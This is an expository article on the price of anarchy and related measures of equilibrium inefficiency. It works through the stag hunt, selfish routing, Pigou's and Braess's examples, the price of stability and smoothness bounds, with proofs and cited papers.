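# The price of anarchy and the waste of costly signalling

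## Games, equilibria and social welfare

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on others' choices as well as her own. When people each do the best they can for themselves, they can all end up worse off than under a sensible central plan, and economists and computer scientists have done much work to measure this loss. The best-known measure is the price of anarchy, the ratio between the worst equilibrium of a game and the best outcome a planner could impose. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) proposed it in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, to measure how much performance a network like the internet loses because its users act selfishly and without coordination. A much newer measure, the waste ratio, applies when people take costly actions to prove their quality to others, as a student may do by taking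 a hard degree. Frankel and Kartik (2026) introduce it in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* as the share of the reward that is used up by the cost of proving quality.

How much do players lose by pursuing their own interests? Is that loss better measured by a worst-case ratio or by an exact figure for one equilibrium?

### A game with a good and a bad equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function that gives each player a number for every combination of actions. The players choose separately and make no binding agreements.

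Two hunters, for example, each decide whether to go after a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while one person can catch hares alone. Shah, in *Game Theory 2*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the game these payoffs, with hunter 1's number first:

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

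A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 2, so both stay. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 1 to 0, so both stay again. Each would much prefer the stag equilibrium, but reaching it requires both to switch, and the definition rules out only profitable changes by a single player.

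Both of these are pure equilibria, in which each player settles on one action. A player can also use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities, and her payoff is then an average. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) showed that in equilibrium a player puts probability only on actions that do best against what the others are doing. A hunter will therefore randomise only if stag and hare give her the same average payoff. When the other hunter goes for stag with probability $p$, stag gives $4p$ on average and hare gives $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. These are equal at $p = 1/3$, so there is a third equilibrium in which each hunter goes for stag one time in three and expects a payoff of $4/3$.

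Mixed strategies matter because some games have no pure equilibrium. If players may randomise, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. Nash's proof uses a continuous map that takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would earn her more than her current expected payoff. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves at least one combination unchanged. At that combination, no player has an action that would earn her more than her expected payoff, so it is an equilibrium.

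The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique or good for the players. One of Nash's own examples gives both players a payoff of 1 if they choose one specific pair of actions and 0 otherwise. If both choose their other action, that is still an equilibrium, since neither can get more than 0 by changing action alone. Nash offered it as an example of instability, and real players seem unlikely to stay there for long, since neither would lose anything by trying something else. A measure based on the worst equilibrium must still include it, unless the measure uses a stricter definition of equilibrium.

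### Adding up the payoffs

The usual objective for ranking outcomes for the group as a whole is social welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs. In many applications, players want to minimize a quantity such as minutes of delay, and the objective is then social cost, the sum of all players' costs. The optimum is the outcome with the highest welfare or the lowest cost, whether or not it is an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the optimum has welfare 8, and the three equilibria have welfare 8, 2 and $8/3$.

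Adding up the players' costs is only one way to measure social cost. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in the textbook chapter *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, also consider the egalitarian objective, which is the largest cost that any single player bears. If one outcome costs two players 1 and 5, and another costs them 4 each, a planner who minimises the sum picks the first, while a planner who minimises the largest cost picks the second. Adding up costs also requires a common unit. Roughgarden and Tardos think it reasonable where payoffs stand for something concrete, like money or delay. Where a payoff only expresses which outcomes a player prefers, they use a weaker criterion, by which an outcome is inefficient if some other outcome is better for everybody.

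The standard measure divides an objective's value in equilibrium by its value at the optimum. For costs this ratio is at least 1. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Roughgarden and Tardos use, each of two players bears a cost of 4 in the only equilibrium, when both could have borne only 2, so the ratio of total costs is $8/4 = 2$. For welfare the ratio is at most 1. The bad equilibrium of the stag hunt has a ratio of $2/8 = 1/4$, and the good one has a ratio of 1. For both costs and welfare, a ratio of 1 means that the equilibrium achieves the optimum. Some authors, including Shah, divide the optimum by the equilibrium value for welfare, and would report the bad stag-hunt equilibrium as 4, the reciprocal of $1/4$.

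Converting a cost ratio to a welfare ratio is less simple. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma also receives a benefit of 10 just for taking part. Welfare is then $20 - 8 = 12$ in equilibrium and $20 - 4 = 16$ at best, a ratio of $3/4$, while the cost ratio is still 2. The players lose 4 units by either measure, but the two ratios compare that loss with different totals. Similarly, adding 10 to every payoff in the stag hunt gives no hunter a reason to behave differently, but it raises the bad equilibrium's ratio from 0.25 to $22/28$, or about 0.79. Such a ratio is meaningful only if there is a reason for the choice of zero.

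### Private types and the prior

Each hunter knows the other's payoffs, but a bidder in an auction usually does not know what the object is worth to her rivals. This was a problem for game theorists because what a player does depends on what she believes about her rival's payoffs, what she believes her rival believes about hers, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, cut this regress short by supposing that a lottery before play assigns each player a type, meaning her private information, such as her costs, her ability or her willingness to pay. Each player sees only her own type, but all of them know the probabilities in the lottery, which economists now call the prior distribution. Ignorance about the rules of the game thus becomes ignorance about the outcome of a chance move, which existing theory could already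 handle.

A drawback of the device is that it requires assuming everybody's beliefs derive from one shared distribution. Harsanyi was aware of this and extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not. Manea also points out in *Bayesian Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that there is often no actual moment before the players learned their types. The lottery may therefore be only a way of writing down what people believe now.

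In a game with types a strategy is a plan that names an action for every type the player might turn out to have. A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a set of such plans under which every type of every player does as well as it can, in expectation over the types of the others. In symbols, write $t_i$ for player $i$'s type, $s_i$ for her plan and $u_i$ for her payoff, with the subscript $-i$ for everyone else. Then for every player $i$, every type $t_i$ and every alternative action $a$,

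$$E\big[u_i(s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i}); t_i) \mid t_i\big] \;\ge\; E\big[u_i(a, s_{-i}(t_{-i}); t_i) \mid t_i\big].$$

Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, work through a simple auction in which two bidders submit sealed bids for one object, and the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. Each bidder's type is her value for the object, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half her value. To see why, suppose a bidder has value $v$ and her rival bids half his value. A bid of $b$, up to one half, wins when the rival's value is below $2b$, which happens with probability $2b$. Her expected payoff is therefore $2b(v - b)$, which is highest at $b = v/2$. For example, a bidder with value 0.8 who bids 0.4 wins with probability 0.8 and gains 0.4 if she wins, so her expected payoff is 0.32. Bidding 0.3 or 0.5 would reduce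 it to 0.30. Because both bidders bid half their values, the one with the higher value always wins, so this equilibrium achieves the optimal social welfare.

### Before, during and after

With private types, one can judge an outcome at three stages. Ex ante, before anyone's type is known, each bidder in this auction expects a payoff of $1/6$. At the interim stage, a bidder knows her own value but not her rival's, and with a value of 0.8 she expects a payoff of 0.32. Ex post, all the values are known. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the winner gains 0.4 and the loser gains nothing.

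The choice of moment hardly matters for finding equilibria. A plan that is best for each type is also best on average, and Manea notes that the converse holds whenever every type has positive probability. The choice matters a great deal for judging equilibria, as an example in Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), shows. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. All four combinations are equally likely, and each trader knows only his or her own value. Myerson calls a trader "strong" if he or she has little to gain from a sale (the seller at $80, the buyer at $20) and "weak" otherwise. A mediator asks both for their values and then announces whether they trade and at what price.

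The mediator can choose between two plans. Under both, two weak traders trade at $50 and two strong traders do not trade. The plans differ when a weak trader meets a strong one. Under Plan A, they trade with probability $5/6$, at a price that leaves the strong trader no profit. Under Plan B, they trade with probability $1/2$, at a price that gives the strong trader the entire $20 gain. Honesty is an equilibrium under either plan.

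| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit per trader, ex ante | $16.67 | $15 |
| Expected profit of a weak trader, interim | $33.33 | $25 |
| Expected profit of a strong trader, interim | $0 | $5 |
| Chance of missing a beneficial trade | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Before learning their types, both traders would choose Plan A. A trader who knows that he is strong would choose Plan B, but the ex ante average doesn't show this. Ex post, both plans sometimes leave the object with the wrong person.

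The size of the loss also depends on the benchmark. A planner who could see the values would arrange every beneficial trade, for an expected welfare of $35. Plan A produces $33.33, about 95 per cent of that, and Plan B produces $30, about 86 per cent. But Myerson shows that no plan can miss fewer beneficial trades than Plan A if the traders may lie about their values or refuse to take part. Plan A's 5 per cent shortfall is therefore a loss only by comparison with an all-knowing planner, because no real mediator could avoid it. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, had earlier distinguished six concepts of efficiency, according to when a plan is judged and whether the standard allows for the players' incentives.

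### Transfers and burned costs

When the bidder with value 0.8 wins the auction, she pays the seller 0.4. The seller gains what she loses, so the payment is a transfer and not a social loss. Roughgarden and colleagues therefore count welfare in an auction as the bidders' payoffs plus the seller's revenue, which here comes to $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$, the winner's full value for the object.

Now suppose the prize is access to a computer network, and the winner's computer must carry out pointless calculations that cost her 0.4. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* mentions schemes of this sort as a defence against spam. The winner loses as much as before, but nobody receives what she loses, so her expense is a burned cost. Society is left with $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. Hartline and Roughgarden, who wrote the paper, call this the residual surplus, which is the value of the allocation minus the costs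 burned to reach it.

The bidders have no reason to behave differently in the two cases, because each weighs her own gain against her own expense, regardless of where the expense goes. The same equilibrium, with the same winner and the same private payoffs, can therefore be fully efficient or waste half the value of the prize. Frankel and Kartik treat the cost of a signal as wasted, but acknowledge that some of what people do to impress others is useful in itself, such as education, which also builds skills.

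## The price of anarchy: definition and first bounds

### The cost of lacking coordination

Computer scientists compared algorithms' results with an optimum long before they applied the idea to games. An online algorithm has to act on each request before later ones arrive. Its competitive ratio is its cost divided by the lowest cost possible if all the requests were known in advance, for the worst sequence of requests. An approximation algorithm has all the information but too little computing time to find the best solution. Its approximation ratio is the cost of the solution it finds divided by the cost of the best one, again in the worst case. In 1999 Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed a similar ratio for people who have enough information and computing power but nobody to coordinate them.

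In a single game with costs, this ratio is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal cost. For a family of games, the price of anarchy is the highest value the ratio can reach in any of them.

A ratio is useful partly because network designers often have to fix the rules before they know how much traffic will arrive. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, in *Coordination Mechanisms*, point out that in general no single set of rules minimises the cost of the worst equilibrium for every possible load. Dividing that cost by the optimal cost for each load lets a designer judge the rules across all loads.

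Earlier research on networks had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, because it aimed to reach the optimum through implicit coordination. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to know how much a system loses without coordination, so they used the worst equilibrium instead. They called their measure the coordination ratio. Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in a 2001 paper, *Algorithms, Games, and the Internet*, and it gradually replaced the older term.

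### Traffic on parallel links

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou first applied the measure to a network of $m$ identical parallel links from one origin to one destination. There are $n$ agents, and agent $i$ must send all her traffic, an amount $w_i$, over a single link. Her delay is the total traffic on that link, including her own. This is realistic if the link breaks traffic into packets and serves the agents in turn. The same model describes jobs that share $m$ identical machines.

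The social cost is the load on the busiest link or, if agents randomise, the expected value of that load. The optimum, opt, is the lowest maximum load that any assignment can achieve. Finding it is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and the benchmark is therefore a planner with unlimited computing power. The proofs use only two facts about opt. It is at least as large as any single agent's traffic, since some link must carry that traffic, and at least as large as the average load per link, $\sum_k w_k/m$.

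Let $p_i^j$ be the probability that agent $i$ chooses link $j$, and let $M^j$ be the expected traffic on that link. If agent $i$ chooses link $j$, she bears her own traffic in full plus whatever she expects from the others, so her expected delay is

$$c_i^j = w_i + \sum_{k \neq i} p_k^j w_k = M^j + (1 - p_i^j)\,w_i.$$

In equilibrium, she puts positive probability only on links where this delay is lowest.

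Two agents each have one unit of traffic to send over one of two links. In one equilibrium, they use different links, which is optimal and gives a maximum load of 1. In another, each agent chooses a link by tossing a fair coin. Either link then gives her an expected delay of 1.5, so she has no reason to prefer either. Half the time the agents choose the same link and the maximum load is 2, and otherwise it is 1. The expected maximum load is therefore 1.5, and its ratio to the optimum is $3/2$.

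No equilibrium on two identical links is worse than this, whatever the number of agents and the size of their traffic. The proof begins with a bound on one agent's expected delay $c_i$, which holds for any number of links. Because she uses only her best links, her delay is at most the average of $c_i^j$ over all of them:

$$c_i \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \left[M^j + (1-p_i^j)\,w_i\right] = \frac{\sum_k w_k}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,w_i.$$

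Neither the average load nor $w_i$ can exceed the optimum, so $c_i \le (2 - 1/m)\,\text{opt}$.

To get from one agent's delay to the maximum load, let $q_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ is on the busiest link, with some fixed rule for ties. The expected maximum load is then $\sum_i q_i w_i$. Let $t_{ik}$ be the probability that agents $i$ and $k$ choose the same link. Two agents can both be on the busiest link only if they have chosen the same one, so $q_i + q_k \le 1 + t_{ik}$. Agent $i$'s expected delay is also equal to $w_i + \sum_{k\neq i} t_{ik}w_k$. With $m = 2$, the bound on $c_i$ therefore implies that she expects to share her link with at most half of the others' traffic. Multiplying $q_i + q_k \le 1 + t_{ik}$ by $w_k$ and adding up over the other agents gives

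$$\sum_{k \ne i}(q_i + q_k)\,w_k \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}\sum_{k \neq i} w_k.$$

If every $q_i$ is at most $3/4$, the expected maximum load is at most three quarters of all traffic. Since all traffic together is at most $2\,\text{opt}$, the expected maximum is at most $\frac{3}{2}\,\text{opt}$. If some agent has $q_i$ above $3/4$, rearranging the inequality gives

$$\sum_k q_k w_k \le \left(\tfrac{3}{2} - q_i\right)\sum_k w_k + \left(2q_i - \tfrac{3}{2}\right)w_i \le \left(\tfrac{3}{2} - q_i\right)2\,\text{opt} + \left(2q_i - \tfrac{3}{2}\right)\text{opt} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,\text{opt}.$$

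The ratio can be higher if the two links have different speeds. Suppose the speeds are 1 and $\varphi \approx 1.618$, the golden ratio, and two agents have loads of $\varphi$ and 1. A planner would put the larger load on the faster link, and both agents would finish in time 1. If the loads are swapped, the agent with the larger load takes time $\varphi$ on the slow link. She gains nothing by moving to the fast link, where the combined load would take $(1+\varphi)/\varphi = \varphi$. The other agent would lose by moving to the slow link, so this is an equilibrium with a ratio of $\varphi$. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used a family of examples, of which this is the extreme case, to show that the price of anarchy for two unequal links is at least $\varphi$. They did not prove a matching upper bound.

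### One equilibrium, two verdicts

The coin-tossing example extends to $m$ agents with one unit of traffic each, who choose among $m$ identical links with equal probability. This is an equilibrium because every link has the same expected delay. The optimum is still 1, with one agent on each link. Counting the possible assignments for small networks gives these figures:

| Number of links and agents | Expected delay of each agent | Expected load on the busiest link |
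|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.13 |

An agent's expected delay is $2 - 1/m$, which is always below 2, but the expected load on the busiest link grows without limit as $m$ increases. It equals the expected number of balls in the fullest bin when $m$ balls land at random in $m$ bins, and mathematicians had already shown that this number grows in proportion to $\log m/\log\log m$. A given bin receives $k$ or more balls with a probability of very roughly $1/k!$, so some bin is likely to reach $k$ as long as $k!$ is not much larger than $m$. With $10!$ agents and as many links, or about 3.6 million of each, the busiest link would carry between nine and ten agents on average, although each agent would still expect a delay of just under 2.

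If the planner cares about the busiest link, the price of anarchy therefore grows without bound as the number of links grows. The sum of the agents' delays in the same equilibrium is less than twice its optimal value. The bound of $2 - 1/m$ on each agent's expected delay holds in every equilibrium on identical links, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of objective.

The two differ only when agents randomise. In a pure equilibrium, the maximum load is the delay of the agents on the busiest link, so it is also at most $2 - 1/m$ times the optimum.

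For three or more links, the upper bounds in the 1999 paper were far from the lower ones. Milosavljevic (2004), in *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy in the KP Model*, gives the original upper bound for identical links as $3 + \sqrt{4m \ln m}$, which is about 46 for 100 links. Czumaj and Vöcking (2002), in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*, settled the question by showing that the price of anarchy grows like $\log m/\log\log m$ for identical links and slightly faster, like $\log m/\log\log\log m$, when links may have different speeds.

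Czumaj and Vöcking's upper bound for links of unequal speed has two parts. The first limits the highest expected load on any link. Expected load cannot fall too steeply from the faster links to the slower ones, because agents on the crowded links would then move. The second limits how far random choices can push the actual load on some link above its expected value. As Milosavljevic explains, even pure equilibria can have ratios that grow without limit when speeds differ.

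### Selfish routing with many small users

In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) extended the analysis to networks of any shape. They also changed the model so that each user controls a negligible share of the traffic, like one car on a motorway, and the social cost is the total travel time of all users instead of the load on the busiest link. In equilibrium, all the routes in use between the same two places take equally long, and no unused route is faster.

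This model avoids the problem of choosing among equilibria. If the delay on each road is continuous and never falls as traffic increases, an equilibrium exists and all equilibria have the same total travel time. This is because the equilibria are exactly the traffic patterns that minimise a certain convex function. The function is the sum, over all roads, of the area under the road's delay curve from zero up to the traffic on that road.

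The simplest bad case is Pigou's example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes one hour, and the narrow road takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so in equilibrium everybody uses it and everybody takes an hour. If a planner sends a fraction $x$ along the narrow road, the average travel time is

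$$x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1,$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$. Half of the drivers then take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is $1/(3/4) = 4/3$. No driver is worse off under the plan than in equilibrium, but it is not stable, because each driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching. Drivers consider their own delay of $x$ and ignore the delay they cause to others, which adds another $x$ to the total for each extra unit of traffic.

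Braess's paradox is a more surprising example with the same ratio. Drivers have two routes, each with one stretch that always takes an hour and one that takes $x$ hours, in opposite orders. They split evenly and each takes 1.5 hours. Now suppose someone adds an instant connection between the midpoints of the routes, so that drivers can take both $x$-hour stretches and avoid the one-hour stretches. In the new equilibrium they all do this, and each takes 2 hours. The new road has made every driver slower, while the optimum is still 1.5 hours.

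Roughgarden and Tardos proved that $4/3$ is the worst possible ratio when delays are affine, meaning that the delay on each road is $d_e(x) = a_e x + b_e$ with $a_e$ and $b_e$ not negative. Hoefer (2019), in *Prices of Anarchy and Stability*, a set of lecture slides, presents a shorter proof by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses. Let $f_e$ be the equilibrium traffic on road $e$ and let $g_e$ be the traffic on it under any other plan that serves the same journeys. The total travel time in equilibrium is $C(f) = \sum_e f_e\,d_e(f_e)$. If delays stayed fixed at their equilibrium levels, no other plan could reduce the total, because everybody is already on a fastest route. Therefore

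$$C(f) \le \sum_e g_e\,d_e(f_e) = C(g) + \sum_e g_e\left[d_e(f_e) - d_e(g_e)\right].$$

With affine delays, each term in the last sum equals $a_e\,g_e(f_e - g_e)$. For a given $f_e$, the product $g_e(f_e - g_e)$ is largest when $g_e$ is half of $f_e$, so the term is at most $a_e f_e^2/4$. This in turn is at most a quarter of $f_e\,d_e(f_e)$, the road's contribution to $C(f)$. Adding up over the roads gives

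$$C(f) \le C(g) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,C(f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C(f) \le \tfrac{4}{3}\,C(g).$$

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the network, so a large, complicated road system cannot have a higher price of anarchy than Pigou's two roads. The bound also limits Braess's paradox, since closing roads cannot reduce the total travel time by more than a quarter if delays are affine. The bound requires each user to control a negligible share of the traffic. If there are finitely many users and each must send one unit of traffic along a single route, the bound for affine delays rises to $5/2$.

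### Steeper delays and a different benchmark

If delays can rise more steeply with traffic, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose the narrow road in Pigou's example takes $x^p$ hours instead of $x$. In equilibrium, all drivers still use it and take an hour. The planner minimizes total travel time, $x^{p+1} + (1 - x)$, by setting $(p+1)x^p = 1$. This sends a fraction $(p+1)^{-1/p}$ of the drivers along the narrow road and gives an average travel time of $1 - p\,(p+1)^{-(p+1)/p}$.

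| $p$ | Share on the narrow road at the optimum | Average time at the optimum (hours) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.750 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.465 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.285 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.055 | 18.3 |

When $p$ is 100, moving fewer than 5 per cent of drivers to the wide road cuts the journey on the narrow road from an hour to about 36 seconds. No driver would volunteer to move, because the wide road still takes an hour. As $p$ grows, the optimal average journey time tends to zero and the price of anarchy tends to infinity.

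The total travel time in equilibrium can be arbitrarily many times the lowest possible total for the same traffic, but Roughgarden and Tardos found that it is at most the lowest possible total for twice as much traffic, provided that delays are continuous and never fall as traffic increases. In the example with a very large $p$, a planner with twice as many drivers can get almost half of them through the narrow road in almost no time, but the rest must take the wide road at an hour each, so the total is about the same as in the original equilibrium.

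### The price of stability

Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, note that in many networks a protocol proposes a solution, which each user can accept or reject. The protocol's designer can then look for the best equilibrium and propose it, and no user will have a reason to depart from it. The price of stability is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the optimal cost. It measures how much is lost by requiring a solution that nobody wants to leave.

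Anshelevich and colleagues study users who build a network and split the cost of each connection equally among those who use it. Suppose $k$ users want to connect the same two points, and they can build a link that costs 1 or a link that costs $k$. If they all use the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched to the cheap link alone would also pay 1, so this is an equilibrium. It costs $k$ times as much in total as the cheap link, so the price of anarchy is $k$. Sharing the cheap link is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

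Even the best equilibrium can be worse than the optimum. Suppose user $i$ can build a private connection for $1/i$ or join a shared one that costs slightly more than 1 in total. The optimum is for all $k$ users to share. But each would then pay slightly more than $1/k$, and user $k$ can save money by building her own connection for exactly $1/k$. The remaining users now pay slightly more than $1/(k-1)$ each, so user $k-1$ also leaves, and so on until nobody shares. The only equilibrium costs

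$$H(k) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k},$$

which is about 2.9 for ten users and 5.2 for a hundred.

This is the worst possible case for the price of stability when users share costs in this way. To prove it, Anshelevich and colleagues assign the number $c\,H(x)$ to each connection that costs $c$ and has $x$ users, and call the sum over all connections in use the potential. A person who becomes the $x$-th user of a connection pays $c/x$, and the potential rises by that amount when she joins and falls by it when she leaves. A switch that saves a user money therefore reduces the potential by exactly what she saves.

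Suppose users start at the optimum and switch one at a time for as long as anybody can save. Each switch lowers the potential, and there are finitely many arrangements, so they eventually reach an equilibrium. The potential of an arrangement is at least its total cost and at most $H(k)$ times that cost. The equilibrium therefore costs no more than the starting potential, which was at most $H(k)$ times the optimal cost.

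On identical parallel links, the price of stability is 1. An agent who gains by moving ends up on a link with a smaller load than her old link had, so if agents start from an optimal assignment and make only such moves, the maximum load never rises. The price of anarchy therefore grows logarithmically only because it is defined by the worst equilibrium. In routing with many small users the two prices are equal, as Hoefer notes, because all equilibria have the same total travel time.

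### Will players end up in the worst equilibrium?

The worst equilibrium may be one that real players would quickly leave. Chung, Ligett and colleagues criticise the price of anarchy in *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy* for taking the worst case over all Nash equilibria, even though some survive small disturbances much better than others. In a version of their example, two agents each have a job to run on one of two machines. Each job takes 1 minute on the machine that suits it and 100 minutes on the other, and the two jobs suit different machines. If both jobs are on the wrong machines, both agents wait 100 minutes. An agent who moved alone would share a machine with the other job and wait 101 minutes, so this is an equilibrium with a ratio of 100. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make the ratio as large as one likes. But if one agent moves by mistake, the other can cut her wait from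 101 minutes to 1 by moving too, which brings them to the optimum.

Chung and colleagues exclude equilibria like this one by modelling agents who play repeatedly, copy whatever worked best for them in recent rounds and occasionally choose at random. They keep only the outcomes whose long-run probability stays positive as the chance of a random choice shrinks to zero. With two agents and two machines, the worst of these outcomes costs at most twice the optimum.

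Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, raise a similar doubt about Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's game. They study players who gradually shift probability towards actions that have done well. In almost all games where costs depend on how many players use each resource, these players converge to pure equilibria, and they can avoid the bad outcomes that the price of anarchy allows on parallel links. The coin-tossing equilibrium with two agents shows why this is plausible. If one agent starts to favour the first link even slightly, the other does better by moving to the second, which gives the first agent more reason to use the first link.

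These results use a predicted outcome instead of the worst equilibrium, and the prediction is only as good as the model of learning behind it. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, defends using the worst case because a bound on every equilibrium makes it unnecessary to predict which one will occur. On two identical links, for example, the expected maximum load is at most 50 per cent above the optimum whether the agents choose links by coin toss or use separate links.

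This defence is strong when the price of anarchy is small. A large value shows only that some equilibrium is bad, and we need a theory of behaviour to judge whether players are likely to reach it. The same difficulty arises in signalling games, which can have many equilibria with very different costs.

The defence also assumes that players reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden accepts that a bound on Nash equilibria means little if players do not reach one, so he looked for bounds that also apply to players who are still learning.

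## Smoothness: one inequality that bounds every equilibrium

Many proofs of price-of-anarchy bounds follow the same pattern. They compare each player's cost in equilibrium with her cost if she alone switched to the action a planner would choose for her, and they use the equilibrium assumption nowhere else. Roughgarden generalised this pattern into a method he called a smoothness argument. Because the method relies so little on equilibrium, its bounds also cover players who randomise, coordinate through a shared signal, or are still learning.

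### The inequality and the bound

Take a game in which player $i$ pays $C_i(s)$ when the players' actions are $s$, and let $\text{cost}(s) = \sum_i C_i(s)$. Let $s^*$ be another outcome, such as the optimum, and write $(s_i^*, s_{-i})$ for the outcome in which player $i$ alone switches to her action in $s^*$ while everyone else keeps to $s$. The game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth, for numbers $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$, if

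$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \lambda\,\text{cost}(s^*) + \mu\,\text{cost}(s)$$

for every pair of outcomes $s$ and $s^*$. The left side is not the cost of any single outcome. It adds up a separate thought experiment for each player, in which only that player moves. Tardos, in *Networks Games 2*, a set of lecture slides, gives the intuition: if $s^*$ is much cheaper than $s$, players moving one at a time can already capture some of the saving.

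Now suppose that $s$ is a pure Nash equilibrium and $s^*$ is the optimum. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cost}(s) &= \sum_i C_i(s) && \text{(definition of total cost)}\\
&\le \sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) && \text{(equilibrium)}\\
&\le \lambda\,\text{cost}(s^*) + \mu\,\text{cost}(s) && \text{(smoothness)}.
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting $\mu\,\text{cost}(s)$ from both sides and dividing by $1-\mu$ gives

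$$\text{cost}(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,\text{cost}(s^*).$$

The proof uses the equilibrium condition only in the second line, once for each player, to show that she cannot gain by switching to her action in the optimum. Roughgarden (2011), in *Approximation in Algorithmic Game Theory*, points out that this proof needs the smoothness inequality only when $s$ is an equilibrium and $s^*$ is optimal. The definition requires the inequality for all outcomes, and this stronger requirement lets the bound extend beyond Nash equilibria.

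### Traffic that cannot be split

Suppose delays are affine, as in the $4/3$ bound, but each of a finite number of drivers must take a single route. Road $e$ takes $a_e x + b_e$ hours when $x$ drivers use it. Let $x_e$ be the number of drivers on road $e$ in outcome $s$, and $x_e^*$ the number in $s^*$. A driver who switches alone to her route in $s^*$ finds at most $x_e + 1$ drivers on each of its roads, counting herself. Since $x_e^*$ drivers have road $e$ on their route in $s^*$,

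$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \sum_e x_e^*\left[a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e\right].$$

The product $x_e^*(x_e+1)$ mixes the two outcomes, and the proof has to separate them. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found an inequality that does this for all non-negative integers $y$ and $z$:

$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^2.$$

To check it, multiply by 3 and subtract the left side from the right, which leaves

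$$5y^2 + z^2 - 3y(z+1) = \left(z - \tfrac{3}{2}y\right)^2 + \tfrac{11}{4}y^2 - 3y.$$

This is $z^2$ when $y = 0$, and it is positive when $y \ge 2$. When $y = 1$ it is $(z - \frac{3}{2})^2 - \frac{1}{4}$, which is never negative because every integer is at least $\frac{1}{2}$ from $\frac{3}{2}$. It is zero at $z = 1$ and $z = 2$. The inequality would fail at $z = 1.5$, so the proof depends on the number of drivers being an integer.

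Setting $y = x_e^*$ and $z = x_e$ for each road gives

$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \sum_e \left[\tfrac{5}{3}a_e (x_e^*)^2 + b_e x_e^* + \tfrac{1}{3} a_e x_e^2\right] \le \tfrac{5}{3}\,\text{cost}(s^*) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{cost}(s).$$

So $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, and the price of anarchy is at most $(5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2$.

Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved the same bound by another calculation and found a network that attains it. The network has three towns, U, V and W. The one-way roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V each take as many hours as they have drivers, and the roads from V and W back to U take no time. Four drivers can each go direct or through the third town.

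| Driver's journey | Detour | Hours if all go direct | Hours if all take detours | Hours if she alone then goes direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | through W | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| U to W | through V | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| V to W | through U | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| W to V | through U | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **10** | |

No driver gains by giving up her detour while the others keep theirs, so the detours are an equilibrium, with a ratio of $10/4 = 5/2$. Awerbuch and colleagues found that the worst ratio rises to about 2.618 if drivers may have different amounts of traffic to send.

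With many small drivers, one driver's arrival does not change the delay, so the "$+1$" disappears from the calculation. The proof of the $4/3$ bound in the previous section is then a smoothness argument with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/4$.

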